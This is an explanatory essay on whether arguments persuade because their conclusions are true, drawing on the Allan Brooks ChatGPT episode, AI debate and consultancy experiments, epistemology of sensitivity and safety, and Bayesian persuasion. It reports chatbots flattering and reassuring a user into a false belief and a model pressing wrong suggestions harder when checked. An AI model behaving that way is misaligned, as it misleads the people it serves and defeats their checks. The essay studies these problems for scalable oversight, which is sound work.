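# Testing Whether an Argument Persuades Because Its Conclusion Is True

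## Why being convinced does not show that an argument is right

People normally treat a convincing argument as a reason to believe its conclusion. How good a reason it is depends on how easily someone could have made an equally convincing case for the opposite. AI safety researchers study this question because AI systems now produce arguments that their users could not have written and often cannot check. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that users cannot tell whether to accept a claim just by reading such an argument for it.

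The evaluator, called the "judge" in many papers, is the person or model that hears an argument and forms a judgement. The arguer is the person or model that makes the argument. Ground truth is the correct answer, which the people running an experiment know and the evaluator does not.

### A false discovery and a true one

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Ontario who had not finished high school, asked ChatGPT about the number pi. Over the next three weeks its replies convinced him that they had invented a new mathematics that could break the encryption protecting banks and governments. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) recounts how Brooks wrote to cryptographers that his system had breached "post-quantum" algorithms, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, and alerted the US National Security Agency. Neither the mathematics nor the breach was real. Brooks had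 doubts throughout and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, but every answer reassured him, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation. The mathematician Terence Tao, who examined the material for the newspaper, saw that it blurred technical terms with looser senses of the same words, an error Brooks had no way of spotting.

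A second chatbot ended the episode. Brooks had already asked Google's Gemini about the theory in leading terms, and Gemini had replied that, if the theory were viable, his mind would be almost unprecedented. On 24 May he described the case neutrally, as a hypothetical, and Gemini put the odds of a real discovery at "approaching 0%". He then spent half an hour pasting each chatbot's messages into the other until ChatGPT stopped defending the theory. Switching chatbots would probably not have been enough if he had not also started afresh. When the reporters fed excerpts of the original conversation to Gemini and to Anthropic's Claude, both continued it much as ChatGPT had.

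Fourteen months later, a similar-sounding claim turned out to be true. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK, a candidate post-quantum digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. The researcher working with the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the mathematics on which HAWK rests. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected computation needed to recover a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38. The designers withdrew the scheme. One of them, Leo Ducas, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that HAWK was less secure than hoped rather than completely broken. The same article reports that a human reached similar results later that week.

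In outline, both stories involve a chatbot persuading someone outside the field that it has broken a post-quantum scheme. Gemini had also told Brooks that it was fundamentally impossible for a chatbot to solve such cryptographic puzzles. That was a good enough reason to disbelieve him in 2025, but by the summer of 2026 the same reason would have led an evaluator to reject a real result.

Anyone could run the HAWK attack and see whether it worked. Many true results can't be checked so easily. In the same project, the model took a week to find a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. The claim was true, but during that time they had no quick way to distinguish the argument for it from a persuasive argument for a false claim.

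### Why approval is a poor signal

Approval becomes less informative when arguers have something to gain from it. *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on research at OpenAI in 2019, describes a hypothetical physicist who is paid according to how good the answers look to a layperson. The physicist has a reason to give lazy and incorrect answers that look good. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), applies the same reasoning to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots in which people rate a model's outputs and training favours the kinds of output they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the training produces models that merely sound truthful. Flattery is a mild version of the problem. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who read part of Brooks's transcript,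 told the reporters that users tend to like hearing that they are great, so training can easily make models too flattering.

Asking the arguer to defend its answer may not help. MIT Sloan describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees in which a language model responded with more persuasion when users tried to check its answers, even when its suggestions were wrong. Brooks's 50 reality checks fit that pattern.

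Suppose that one claim in ten is true, and that a skilled arguer convinces the evaluator 90% of the time whether the claim is true or false. One in ten of the claims she accepts will be true, the same proportion as before she heard the arguments. If the arguer's success rate with false claims fell to 30%, one in four of the accepted claims would be true. Being convinced is evidence about whether a claim is true only to the extent that the two success rates differ, and an evaluator who hears one argument for one claim doesn't see either rate.

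One response is to stop listening to such arguments. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, defends a limited version of this in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes, and found him obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to those. He stopped going back and forth when he read other cranks, several of them nearly as convincing, whose theories could not all be true together. In effect, he had discovered that arguments in this field could convince him of incompatible conclusions, so he decided to ignore them and defer to professors of archaeology.

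That policy is reasonable for a layman judging arguments about ancient history, but it has a drawback as a general rule. Alexander concedes that only people who still let arguments persuade them can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. An honest AI system with a surprising result could help them do so, but it has to persuade people of something they find improbable, and evaluators who resist all persuasion will reject it along with the frauds.

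Evaluators can therefore accept false claims or reject true ones, and Zhang and colleagues limit the probability of each error. They call a review certified if it accepts a false claim with probability at most δ and accepts a true claim from an honest arguer with probability at least 1 − γ. Lowering one error rate tends to raise the other, because each additional check can catch a false claim but can also reject a true one by accident. An evaluator who rejected everything would reduce δ to zero but learn nothing about which claims are true.

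### Methods that favour the side that is right

Whether an argument convinces someone matters less than whether the same methods would have convinced them if the claim were false. No one can change whether a claim is true, but an experimenter can come close by having the same arguer defend a true answer on one occasion and a false one on another. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) explains that AI persuasion may help to rebuild a shared factual foundation and marginalise false beliefs if it favours true claims, but that otherwise there is more reason to fear that people will use AI to undermine the truth.

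In the 2017 Slate Star Codex post *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, Alexander distinguished symmetric weapons, which work equally well for either side, from asymmetric weapons, which work better for the side that is right. He was answering writers who had decided that facts no longer move people and that the remedy was better storytelling. Storytelling is symmetric because a health institute can film a moving documentary about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. Alexander also counted rhetoric and violence as symmetric. A side that relies on such methods should expect to win about half the time, and then only "by coincidence". His example of an asymmetric weapon is logical debate between people who argue in good faith.

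The essay contains no measurements, and Alexander says that logic has its full advantage only in ideal conditions that may never occur. In the Velikovsky story, arguments about the Bronze Age favoured neither side when Alexander judged them, though they presumably favour the truth when specialists do. This suggests that whether a method is asymmetric depends on who is arguing and who is judging. Sticking to facts does not guarantee asymmetry either, since the companies in the tobacco example sponsored accurate research into every cause of disease except smoking.

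A year after the essay, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a way to train AI that relies on a similar asymmetry. They wanted people to be able to supervise systems more capable than themselves, a problem researchers now call scalable oversight. In their zero-sum debate game, two AI agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

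An example from mathematics shows why a false claim might be harder to defend than a true one. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, which is too many for the judge to count. She then gives separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is false, at least one of these counts must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in the same way, and Bob again picks the false part. After about thirty rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. If Alice's total is true, she can give correct counts in every round, so Bob has no false count to pick.

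Barnes and colleagues ran debates between two people, one honest and one defending a clearly worse answer. They eventually settled on physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when an ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. In the early free-form debates, the dishonest debater could dodge questions, pretend to misunderstand them and steer the discussion away from the weak point. Intelligent, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate still could not reliably find the right answer. The team responded by adding structure, including a form of cross-examination.

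Later experiments usually assign the answers, so one debater has to defend the false one. Researchers often call that debater a liar, but *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* points out that lying also requires believing the claim is false. Michael and colleagues added a comparison called consultancy, in which a single expert defends an assigned answer and the evaluator asks questions. The assigned answer is correct half the time. Consulting a chatbot is similar, except that a chatbot may be right more or less often than that. In their study, human experts argued about short stories that the evaluators could not read. The evaluators chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

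Recent evidence partially supports the 2018 premise. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as the arguer and 507 people as evaluators, on scientific and technological topics that few of them knew. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy, which has no opponent, produced no gain. Results were mixed when weaker AI models were the judges, and some models became less accurate. An opponent therefore seems to help people, but 57.6% accuracy on questions with two possible answers means that they still often accepted the false one.

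### What a test can certify

Researchers have several ways to investigate the counterfactual question. A both-sides test compares how persuasive the same arguer is when defending the true answer and when defending the false one. A rebuttal test checks whether the evaluator's judgement changes after a critic attacks the argument. A durability test checks whether the judgement lasts after time, reflection or further information. Repeating a test with different evaluators shows whether the result depends on the evaluator.

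A good test result may show that a method is reliable, that a single argument is sound or that one person's belief is justified, but showing one of these does not show the others. In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, for example, two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed. They revealed six pixels, three each, to a classifier that could not see the rest. One program had to name the true digit and the other a false one. The honest program won on 88.9% of the images, whereas the classifier was right only 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. That is good evidence for the method on images of this kind. But the false answers that won were concentrated among certain digits, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 4 as a 9. Someone who has just watched a program argue successfully for a 9 should therefore not take 88.9% as the chance that the digit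 is a 9.

To certify an argument, someone has to examine that argument itself. Running the HAWK attack tested the HAWK argument, but it left the AES result from the same model as uncertain as before.

A belief can be true and withstand later evidence even if the method that produced it is unreliable. Suppose that in May 2025 ChatGPT had happened to persuade Brooks that HAWK was weak. His belief would have been true and would have survived everything that came out later. But the conversation would have been no guide to whether HAWK was weak, because ChatGPT would have convinced him just as readily that any other scheme was broken. Philosophers would say that his belief lacked sensitivity (he would have held it even if it were false) and safety (the same method could easily have given him a false one).

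Which kind of certificate matters depends on the decision. A developer choosing how to train a model needs to know about the method, and a standards body deciding whether to drop HAWK needs to know about one argument. When Brooks was about to call the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, he needed to know whether he should act on his belief.

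## Choosing what to change and what to hold fixed

Since the 1970s, philosophers have tried to define conditions like sensitivity and safety exactly, to explain how a belief can be true and still not be knowledge. Anyone designing a test can borrow their definitions. The definitions also show that asking whether the same methods would have persuaded people of the false answer leaves open which facts should change and what counts as the same method.

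### Beliefs that track the truth

Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridgement of part of his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, proposed that a person S knows a claim p when four conditions hold:

1. p is true.
2. S believes p.
3. If p were false, S would not believe p: not-p □→ not-B(p).
4. If p were true, S would believe p: p □→ B(p).

The symbol □→ means "if this were so, that would be so", and B(p) means that S believes p. To evaluate condition 3, we consider only the situations where p is false that are otherwise most like the actual one, which philosophers call the closest possible worlds, and ask whether S believes p there. Condition 3 is now called sensitivity, and condition 4 is called adherence. Nozick used "sensitivity" for both, as Becker and Black note in *The resilience of sensitivity*, and said that a belief meeting both conditions tracks the truth.

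Condition 4 rules out a kind of case that the first three allow. In Nozick's example, a man floats in a tank while psychologists stimulate his brain to give him whatever beliefs they like. One day they make him believe that he is floating in a tank. His belief is true, and he would not hold it if he were not in the tank, so he satisfies condition 3. But they could as easily have given him some other belief, so he might well have been in the tank without believing it. An evaluator is in much the same position when an arguer who can convince her of anything happens to pick a true claim.

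Nozick also uses a case from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. Someone kills a dictator, the newspapers report it, and then all the media falsely deny it. One man misses the denials and keeps his true belief, but he would have given it up if he had heard them. An evaluator who accepts a sound argument, and would have dropped it after one persuasive but mistaken reply, fails condition 4 in the same way. A certified review limits failures of both conditions. Accepting a false claim is a failure of sensitivity, and rejecting a true one is a failure of adherence.

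Both conditions need a further qualification. A grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill or dead, the family would tell her that he was well, to spare her. She would therefore believe it even if it were false, although she can plainly see that it is true. Nozick's solution was to tie the conditions to the method M by which she forms the belief. In the version that Baumann gives in *Nozick's defense of closure*, they become:

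- (not-p and S uses M to settle whether p) □→ S does not believe p on the basis of M
- (p and S uses M to settle whether p) □→ S believes p on the basis of M

The grandmother's method is looking. If he were ill and she looked at him, she would see that he was ill.

When an evaluator listens to an argument, M is roughly "hearing this arguer make a case for p under these rules". Her belief is sensitive if, had p been false, the same arguer making a case for p in the same way would have failed to convince her. Her belief can be sensitive even if some other chatbot could have fooled her, just as the grandmother's belief can be sensitive when she forms it by sight, despite the family's white lie.

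### Safety

Most of Nozick's successors prefer a different condition, safety. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* discusses its three main defenders. Ernest Sosa's version is that if S were to believe p, p would be true (B(p) □→ p). Timothy Williamson holds that someone who knows "could not easily have been wrong in a similar case", and he counts errors about similar claims as well as about p itself. Duncan Pritchard's more lenient version requires the belief, when formed in the same way, to be true in all very close possible worlds and most other nearby ones.

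Sosa's formula is the contrapositive of sensitivity, but the two are not equivalent, because a conditional of this kind can be true when its contrapositive is false. For example, it can be true that if Boris had gone to the party, Olga would still have gone, but false that if Olga had stayed away, Boris would have stayed away too, since he would have gone without her.

Suppose a model argues only for claims that a panel of specialists has checked, and a user believes everything it argues for. As long as the panel is careful, her beliefs are safe, because a false claim could not easily have reached her. But they are not sensitive, because if one of the claims were false and the model still argued for it, she would accept it. Her protection comes entirely from the panel, so she would lose it if the panel were dismissed.

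A belief can also be sensitive without being safe. In a case from Alvin Goldman, Mary's unreliable thermometer happens to show her correct temperature, 38°C. In the closest world where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it, so her actual belief counts as sensitive. In other close worlds she reads the thermometer and gets her temperature wrong, so the belief is not safe. It passes the sensitivity condition only because that condition depends on a single alternative, which is a good reason for a tester to run many trials.

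In *Beware of Safety*, Piller argues that defenders of safety have confused a feature of beliefs with a feature of believers. He says that people who want to find something out want the right answer, whichever it is, and that they get it by being sensitive to the relevant difference. The user in the example has beliefs that are safely true, but her own abilities don't protect her from error. Sensitivity therefore seems the better thing to test when the question is whether an evaluator can judge arguments, and safety when the question is whether the whole arrangement, including the panel, is reliable.

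### Switching the side and switching the truth

Suppose an expert in one of the short-story debates correctly argues that a ship's captain knew about a leak. A tester can switch the side by keeping the story and having the same expert argue that the captain did not know. Or the tester can switch the truth by rewriting the story so that the captain did not know, and having the expert still argue that he did.

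To test condition 3 as Nozick wrote it, the tester must switch the truth, because p has to become false. If the tester switches the side instead, p stays true and the evaluator hears a case for a rival answer that was false from the start. This shows whether the method can produce a false belief on the same question, which is closer to what Williamson means by safety.

Switching the side is easy, since it takes only a question with a known answer and a new instruction to the arguer. But the two answers differ in more than their truth. If most readers would guess that a captain knows about leaks, the expert may do better on that side for that reason, and the persuasion gap (the difference between the scores for the two sides) will reflect plausibility as well as truth. Switching the truth avoids this, because the evaluator hears a case for the same answer both times. But rewriting the text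 to make the other answer true takes a lot of work, and a careless rewrite leaves contradictions, such as a captain who doesn't know about the leak but still orders the crew to the pumps. Switching the truth is impossible for claims about the actual world, such as whether a drug works.

The tester has to decide what to hold fixed. Enoch and Spectre illustrate this with criminal trials in *Sensitivity, Safety, and the Law*. A conviction is sensitive if the court would not have convicted the defendant had he been innocent. If the crime is rare, then without his guilt there would probably have been no crime and no trial, so even a conviction on flimsy evidence counts as sensitive. One could instead ask what the court would have done had he been innocent and still stood trial, or had he also faced similar evidence. Enoch and Spectre stress that the definition of sensitivity cannot settle which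 question to ask, and that the same is true of safety. They would hold the trial fixed, because what would have happened without one is not the concern of the people deciding the case.

The same choice arises with arguments. If HAWK had been sound, Claude might never have reported a weakness, and nobody would have come to believe in one. That would be to Claude's credit, but it would not show whether its audience could have spotted a bad attack. If the tester instead holds every word of the argument fixed, an evaluator who has only the words to go on will respond as she did before, so the test will always count her belief as insensitive. The useful test keeps the arguer's task, rules and effort the same but lets the words change, so the arguer must defend p as best it can now that p is false.

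Requiring the arguer to defend falsehoods removes whatever protection its own honesty provides, so a model that seldom makes false claims unprompted may be safer in ordinary use than its results with assigned answers suggest.

The tester's choice of falsehood also matters. The legal scholar Michael Pardo objected to sensitivity by describing a defendant on trial for possessing at least 500 grams of a drug. A chemist testifies that the amount was over a kilogram, using a process that overestimates by up to a gram. Pardo reasoned that in the closest world where the charge is false, the defendant had just under 500 grams and the chemist would have got it wrong, so good testimony fails the test. Enoch and Spectre reply that the closest number need not be the closest possibility. Perhaps the defendant would not have bothered with less than a kilogram, or the drug comes in packets of 200 grams.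 Similarly, in a persuasion test, nearly everyone will accept a false answer that is very close to the truth, and almost no one will accept an absurd one. The results mean most when the false answers are ones the arguer would plausibly have put forward.

### Claims that could not have been false

The number of primes below a billion could not have been different. A belief is sensitive if the person would not hold it if it were false, and on the usual reading a conditional with an impossible antecedent is automatically true. Anyone who believes the right number therefore has a sensitive belief, even someone who guessed it. Nozick accepted that sensitivity could not be a condition on knowledge of such truths. Any such belief also meets Sosa's version of safety, because a necessary truth is true whenever anyone believes it.

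The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40. The coin lands on the side assigned to the multiplication, which is correct. The resulting belief could not have been false, but it is obviously not knowledge. Pritchard and Williamson can explain why, because they also count errors about other propositions, and the same toss could easily have led the person to believe the division, which is false.

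Testers can do what Pritchard and Williamson do. The true number of primes cannot change, but an arguer can still defend a wrong number, so switching the side works in mathematics as it does elsewhere. The tester can also move to nearby questions. The amount of computation an attack on HAWK requires is a mathematical fact, but a tester could alter the scheme until the attack no longer works and see whether the model can still persuade an evaluator that it does, or plant an error in the derivation of an attack on another scheme. The new questions have to be about as hard to judge as the original, because catching planted errors in school arithmetic doesn't show that an evaluator would catch one in lattice mathematics.

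### What counts as the same method

Suppose 12 of 1,000 patients died after hip operations at one hospital last year, and 30 of 1,000 at another. An arguer reads out these totals, which are complete and correct, and convinces the evaluator that the first hospital had the lower death rate. Would the same method have convinced her if that conclusion had been false?

If the method is "cites statistics", it probably would have misled the evaluator if the claim had been false, because the arguer could have made up the totals and she did not look them up. If the method is "cites real statistics", the arguer could not have made up figures but could have used true ones for the hospital's best month or its youngest patients. Whether she would have noticed depends on her. If the method is "valid proof", meaning a deduction from complete and true totals, it could not have misled her, because no such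 proof of a false claim exists. The verdict therefore changes from fail to "it depends" to pass, although the arguer's words and the evaluator's actions are the same each time.

Philosophers call this the generality problem, and Baumann thinks it probably has no solution. Nozick's defenders and critics can each describe the method in a way that supports their own verdict on whether the person knows. A company and its critics could do the same with a persuasion test. Zhao's distinction in *Sensitivity, Safety, and Epistemic Closure* helps here. Under some descriptions of the method, a person can infer from a premise whether or not it is true, while under others she can do so only if it is true. The description "valid proof" guarantees even more, because it also requires the conclusion to be true, so a pass under it shows nothing about whether the evaluator can tell a valid proof from an invalid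 one.

Alfano (2009), in *Sensitivity theory and the individuation of belief-formation methods*, argues that no single way of dividing up methods suits both of Nozick's conditions, because sensitivity requires fine divisions and adherence requires coarse ones. In the hospital case, for example, the very fine method "deduces it from the true totals of 12 and 30" cannot mislead the evaluator. But if the first hospital had been the better one by slightly different totals, she would have heard a different argument, and so would not have reached the truth by this method. The broader description "cites statistics" covers those different totals, but it also covers the invented ones, which could mislead her. "Valid proof" satisfies both conditions, but only by building truth into the method.

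*On Relativizing the Sensitivity Condition to Belief-Formation Methods* (2024) concludes that there is no principled way to divide methods, since coarse divisions still allow counterexamples and fine ones make a belief trivially insensitive. In the hospital case, the finest descriptions had the opposite effect and guaranteed a pass. The result depends on what a fine description includes. If it covers only how things seemed to the evaluator, down to the last word, she will believe the claim whenever she uses the method, even if it is false. If it covers facts she cannot see, such as whether the totals were true, it can rule out error.

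Nozick thought that the believer had to be able to detect a difference between methods. Williamson and Pritchard reject this requirement. More practically, a tester can describe the method by features that someone or something in the procedure can enforce. If an evaluator works alone and can't look anything up, the method is "cites statistics". If a fact-checker confirms every figure first, it becomes "cites real statistics", and if a program checks each step of a proof, it can fairly be called "valid proof". The philosophical problem remains, because a tester can still describe the arguer or the subject more or less broadly. But the rule stops the tester from crediting the evaluator with a check that nobody made, especially if the tester writes the description down before seeing the results.

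The description of the method should probably include the arguer too. Sanford Goldberg, whose chapter Becker and Black summarise, argues that the best account of learning from testimony refers to both the speaker and the process by which the speaker formed the belief. A model that has searched the medical literature and one that answers from memory would then count as different methods, even if they write identical paragraphs. In *Dretskean sensitivity and higher level knowledge*, Becker (2025) suggests asking about the person's reasons rather than the belief or the method. This suits arguments well, because a critic can ask of each premise whether the arguer could have offered it if the conclusion had been false.

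Zhao's *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in the Sensitivity Subjunctives* raises the separate problem of where to put the method in the conditional. It can go in the if-clause ("if p were false and S used M, S would not believe p") or in the then-clause ("if p were false, S would not believe p through M"). Zhao tests both versions on a grandmother whose eyesight is so bad that she could easily mistake a sick grandson for a healthy one. If he were sick, the family would keep her from seeing him and lie to her, so she would not come to believe by looking that he was well. She therefore passes the then-clause version, even though her eyesight is too poor to tell whether he is well.

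A persuasion test can mislead if the model's method of arguing changes with the truth of the claim. Suppose a model offers proofs for true claims and touching stories for false ones, and the evaluator falls for both. If a claim she believed because of a proof had been false, the model would have told her a story instead. Her trust in proofs would therefore pass the test without anyone checking whether a false proof would convince her. The tester has to hold the method fixed by making the model produce something that looks like a proof for the false claim as well.

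### Objections from induction and closure

Putting the method in the if-clause also creates a problem, according to Zhao, because it rules out knowledge from experience. In an example from Sosa and Pritchard, Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down a well-maintained chute that has never failed, and moments later he believes that the bag is in the basement. Surely he knows this. But if he had dropped the bag and it was not in the basement, it would have snagged on the way down, and he would still have believed it was in the basement.

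Some defenders of sensitivity answer that Ernie knows only that the bag is very probably in the basement. Zhao finds this implausible, since people ordinarily say they know that the sun will rise tomorrow, not just that it probably will. Others answer that if the bag were not in the basement, the most likely reason would be that Ernie had been busy and never dropped it. Zhao objects that Ernie would then not be using his actual method, which includes seeing the bag go down. Moving the method to the then-clause gives the right result for Ernie but brings back the problem of the short-sighted grandmother. Zhao concludes that neither position handles every case.

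The objection matters most when the tester switches the truth. Someone who argues from a long record that a bag has reached the basement, or that a bridge will stand, would make the same argument on the rare occasion when it was wrong, and a reasonable listener would accept it. Failing this test is therefore weak evidence against an argument from experience, provided that the record is real. Switching the side treats such arguments more fairly, because an arguer who has to maintain that the bag is stuck must argue against the whole record and will convince few people unless it can invent a different one.

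The other standard objection is that requiring sensitivity violates closure, the principle that a person who knows p and competently infers q from it thereby knows q. Baumann knows that he is sitting on a chair, and it follows that he is not merely hallucinating that he is. But he would still believe he was not hallucinating even if he were, so this second belief fails the sensitivity requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), results like this have led most epistemologists to reject sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge.

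In Saul Kripke's example, Henry drives through a county full of green fake barns and stops in front of a real one, which is red. If there were no red barn there, he would not believe that there was. If there were no barn there, he might be looking at a green fake and would believe that it was a barn. So he passes the test for "that is a red barn" but fails it for "that is a barn". Some defenders reply that he infers that it is a barn from its being a red barn, and that this method would not have led him to mistake a green fake for a barn. Sherrilyn Roush instead changes the theory by adding a rule that competent inference from something known also gives knowledge. In the paper on closure, Zhao argues that safety has the same problem once methods are taken into account, so closure is no reason to prefer safety.

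Something similar can happen in a test. Suppose that fraudsters invent drug trials but never the raw data, and an evaluator reads about a genuine trial that comes with its data. She may track the claim that a trial with raw data found the drug effective, but not the weaker claim that some trial did, because without a genuine trial she would have accepted an invented one. A good result for one claim therefore doesn't automatically extend to everything that follows from it. If the procedure requires raw data every time, the reply about the red barn applies to her too, and she can safely draw the weaker conclusion.

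Neither objection rules out the test, because a tester does not need sensitivity to be necessary for knowledge. Enoch and Spectre claim only that a sensitive belief is better than an insensitive one, other things being equal. They compare this to the claim that smoking causes cancer, which one healthy smoker does not refute.

### Statistical evidence in court

People already care about sensitivity in law. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, discuss a bus that caused harm. If a witness who is about 70% reliable says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company, a court can hold the company liable. If the only evidence is that the company owns about 70% of the buses in the area, courts typically refuse, although the chance of a mistake is the same. Enoch and his colleagues suggest that the difference is sensitivity. Had the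 bus belonged to someone else, the witness would probably have said so, but the company's market share would have been the same. They define a belief as sensitive if the person would "most probably" not have held it had it been false. This definition suits a tester, who can only count how often evaluators accept false claims.

An evaluator can rely on either kind of evidence. If she accepts an argument because the model has been right on 70% of similar questions, she is using something like market share. If she studies the argument and her judgements are right 70% of the time, she is more like the witness. Her error rate is the same either way, but Enoch and colleagues point out that people put a failed bet on market share down to bad luck and expect an explanation when a witness is wrong. Likewise, an evaluator who has studied an argument and still accepted a false claim has missed something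 specific, and it may be possible to find out what.

Enoch and colleagues ask which of two legal systems readers would choose for their children, one that convicts only on sensitive evidence or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They think the answer is obviously the second, so they do not conclude that courts should give up accuracy for sensitivity. By the same reasoning, someone who only wants right answers should trust the model's record whenever it is more accurate than her own reading of the argument.

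They still care about sensitivity because it affects incentives. Suppose a thousand people watch a match and only ten have bought tickets. If a court will convict any spectator on those numbers alone, buying a ticket gives no protection, so the law gives people no reason to buy one. Similarly, if an audience judges an arguer only by its past record, whether the arguer is right this time makes no difference to whether the audience believes it.

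## How far truthful evidence can move a rational evaluator

An arguer who never says anything false can still convince a perfectly rational evaluator of a false claim, because true evidence sometimes supports a false claim and the arguer may choose which evidence to gather. But the evaluator's confidence before and after the argument sets a limit on how often this can happen, and nothing else affects that limit. Testers can infer that a real evaluator who becomes confident of false claims more often than the limit allows has probably weighed the evidence badly or misunderstood how the arguer selected it.

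### The prosecutor's investigation

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a judge who must convict or acquit a defendant and wants only to reach the right verdict. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30% of such defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely.

The prosecutor chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness. The judge knows what he chose, and he is legally required to report the full result. She acquits everyone if he investigates nothing, and convicts 30% of defendants if his investigation always reveals the truth.

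He does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows that half of the people with this result are guilty, which is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts all 60. She acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent.

She therefore convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty, and she makes no error of reasoning. Her verdict is right in 70 cases out of 100. She would have been right just as often by ignoring the prosecutor and acquitting everyone, so only he benefits from the investigation. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the best investigation for the prosecutor generally leaves the judge certain when she takes the action he least wants, here acquittal, and only barely convinced when she convicts. If she were any surer when convicting, he could have used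 a less accurate investigation to get more innocent people convicted.

### Why the average belief cannot move

After the investigation, the judge gives 60 defendants a 50% probability of guilt and 40 defendants a probability of zero. The average is 30%, which is where she started. This holds for any investigation. If s stands for a possible result, then

Σ P(s) × P(guilty | s) = P(guilty).

Each term on the left is the probability that the result is s and the defendant is guilty. The terms for all possible results add up to the total probability of guilt, which is the prior. If the judge expected the evidence to make her more suspicious on average, she should already be more suspicious. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that rationality imposes no other restriction, because for any spread of beliefs that averages out to the prior, some investigation produces it.

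The prosecutor can still gain because a verdict is all or nothing. If the judge instead imposed a fine in proportion to the probability of guilt, the average fine would be the same whatever the prosecutor investigated. A tester who records only acceptance or rejection may therefore see an arguer get 60% of claims accepted when 30% are true, even if every evaluator is rational. If the tester records probabilities instead, a rise in the average from 30% to 60% shows that something has gone wrong.

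### The limit on false convictions

Let p be the prior and q the confidence that the arguer is aiming for. Suppose the evaluator reaches at least q for a share a of the true claims and a share b of the false ones. Out of all the claims, a fraction pa are true and reach q, and a fraction (1 − p)b are false and reach q. If her confidence is accurate, at least a fraction q of the claims that reach q are true:

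pa / (pa + (1 − p)b) ≥ q.

Rearranging this gives

b ≤ a × p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)).

Since a cannot exceed 1, the share of false claims that reach q is at most p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)). For the prosecutor, with p = 0.3 and q = 0.5, this limit is 3/7, and his investigation reaches it. If the judge required 95% confidence, the prosecutor could get at most 2.3% of innocent defendants convicted.

| Prior | False claims that can reach 50% | 80% | 95% |
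|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 43% | 11% | 2.3% |
| 50% | no limit | 25% | 5.3% |

The row for 50% applies to a consultancy in which the assigned answer is correct half the time. An evaluator there should reach 80% confidence in at most a quarter of the wrong answers. The row for 10% applies to the earlier example, in which one claim in ten was true and a skilled arguer got 90% of the true claims and 90% of the false claims accepted. A rational evaluator who accepted claims at 50% confidence would have accepted at most 11% of the false ones.

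The version of the formula that includes a compares the arguer's success with false claims to its success with true ones. Whenever q is higher than p, the multiplier is less than 1, so a rational evaluator who hears arguments for true and false claims will reach q more often for the true ones, provided that she ever reaches it. This holds even if the arguer chooses evidence manipulatively.

### Stopping when the evaluator is convinced

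An arguer might keep presenting true evidence and stop as soon as the evaluator is convinced. This strategy works on significance tests. A researcher who keeps collecting data and testing after each batch will eventually get as small a p-value as he likes, even if there is no effect. The strategy does not work on someone who uses Bayes' rule, a 1963 result for which *Derivation of Kerridge's law* (Fowlie, 2021) gives a short proof.

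By Bayes' rule, the odds on a claim after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. Moving an evaluator from 30% (odds of 3 to 7) to 95% (19 to 1) takes a ratio of about 44. Every possible record of evidence that leaves her at 95% or more when the arguer stops is therefore at least 44 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The arguer stops only once, so at most one of these records can occur, and their probabilities if the claim is true add up to no more than 1. If the claim is false, they add up to no more than 1/44, or 2.3%. This limit holds for any stopping rule, so an arguer who plans to continue until the evaluator is 95% sure of a false claim has at least a 97.7% chance of never getting her there.

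The general form of this result is Ville's inequality, which is easiest to understand through gambling. If the claim is false, the likelihood ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. It starts at 1, and its expected value stays at 1. A gambler who starts with £1 and cannot borrow has at most a 1 in 44 chance of ever holding £44, no matter how she decides when to quit.

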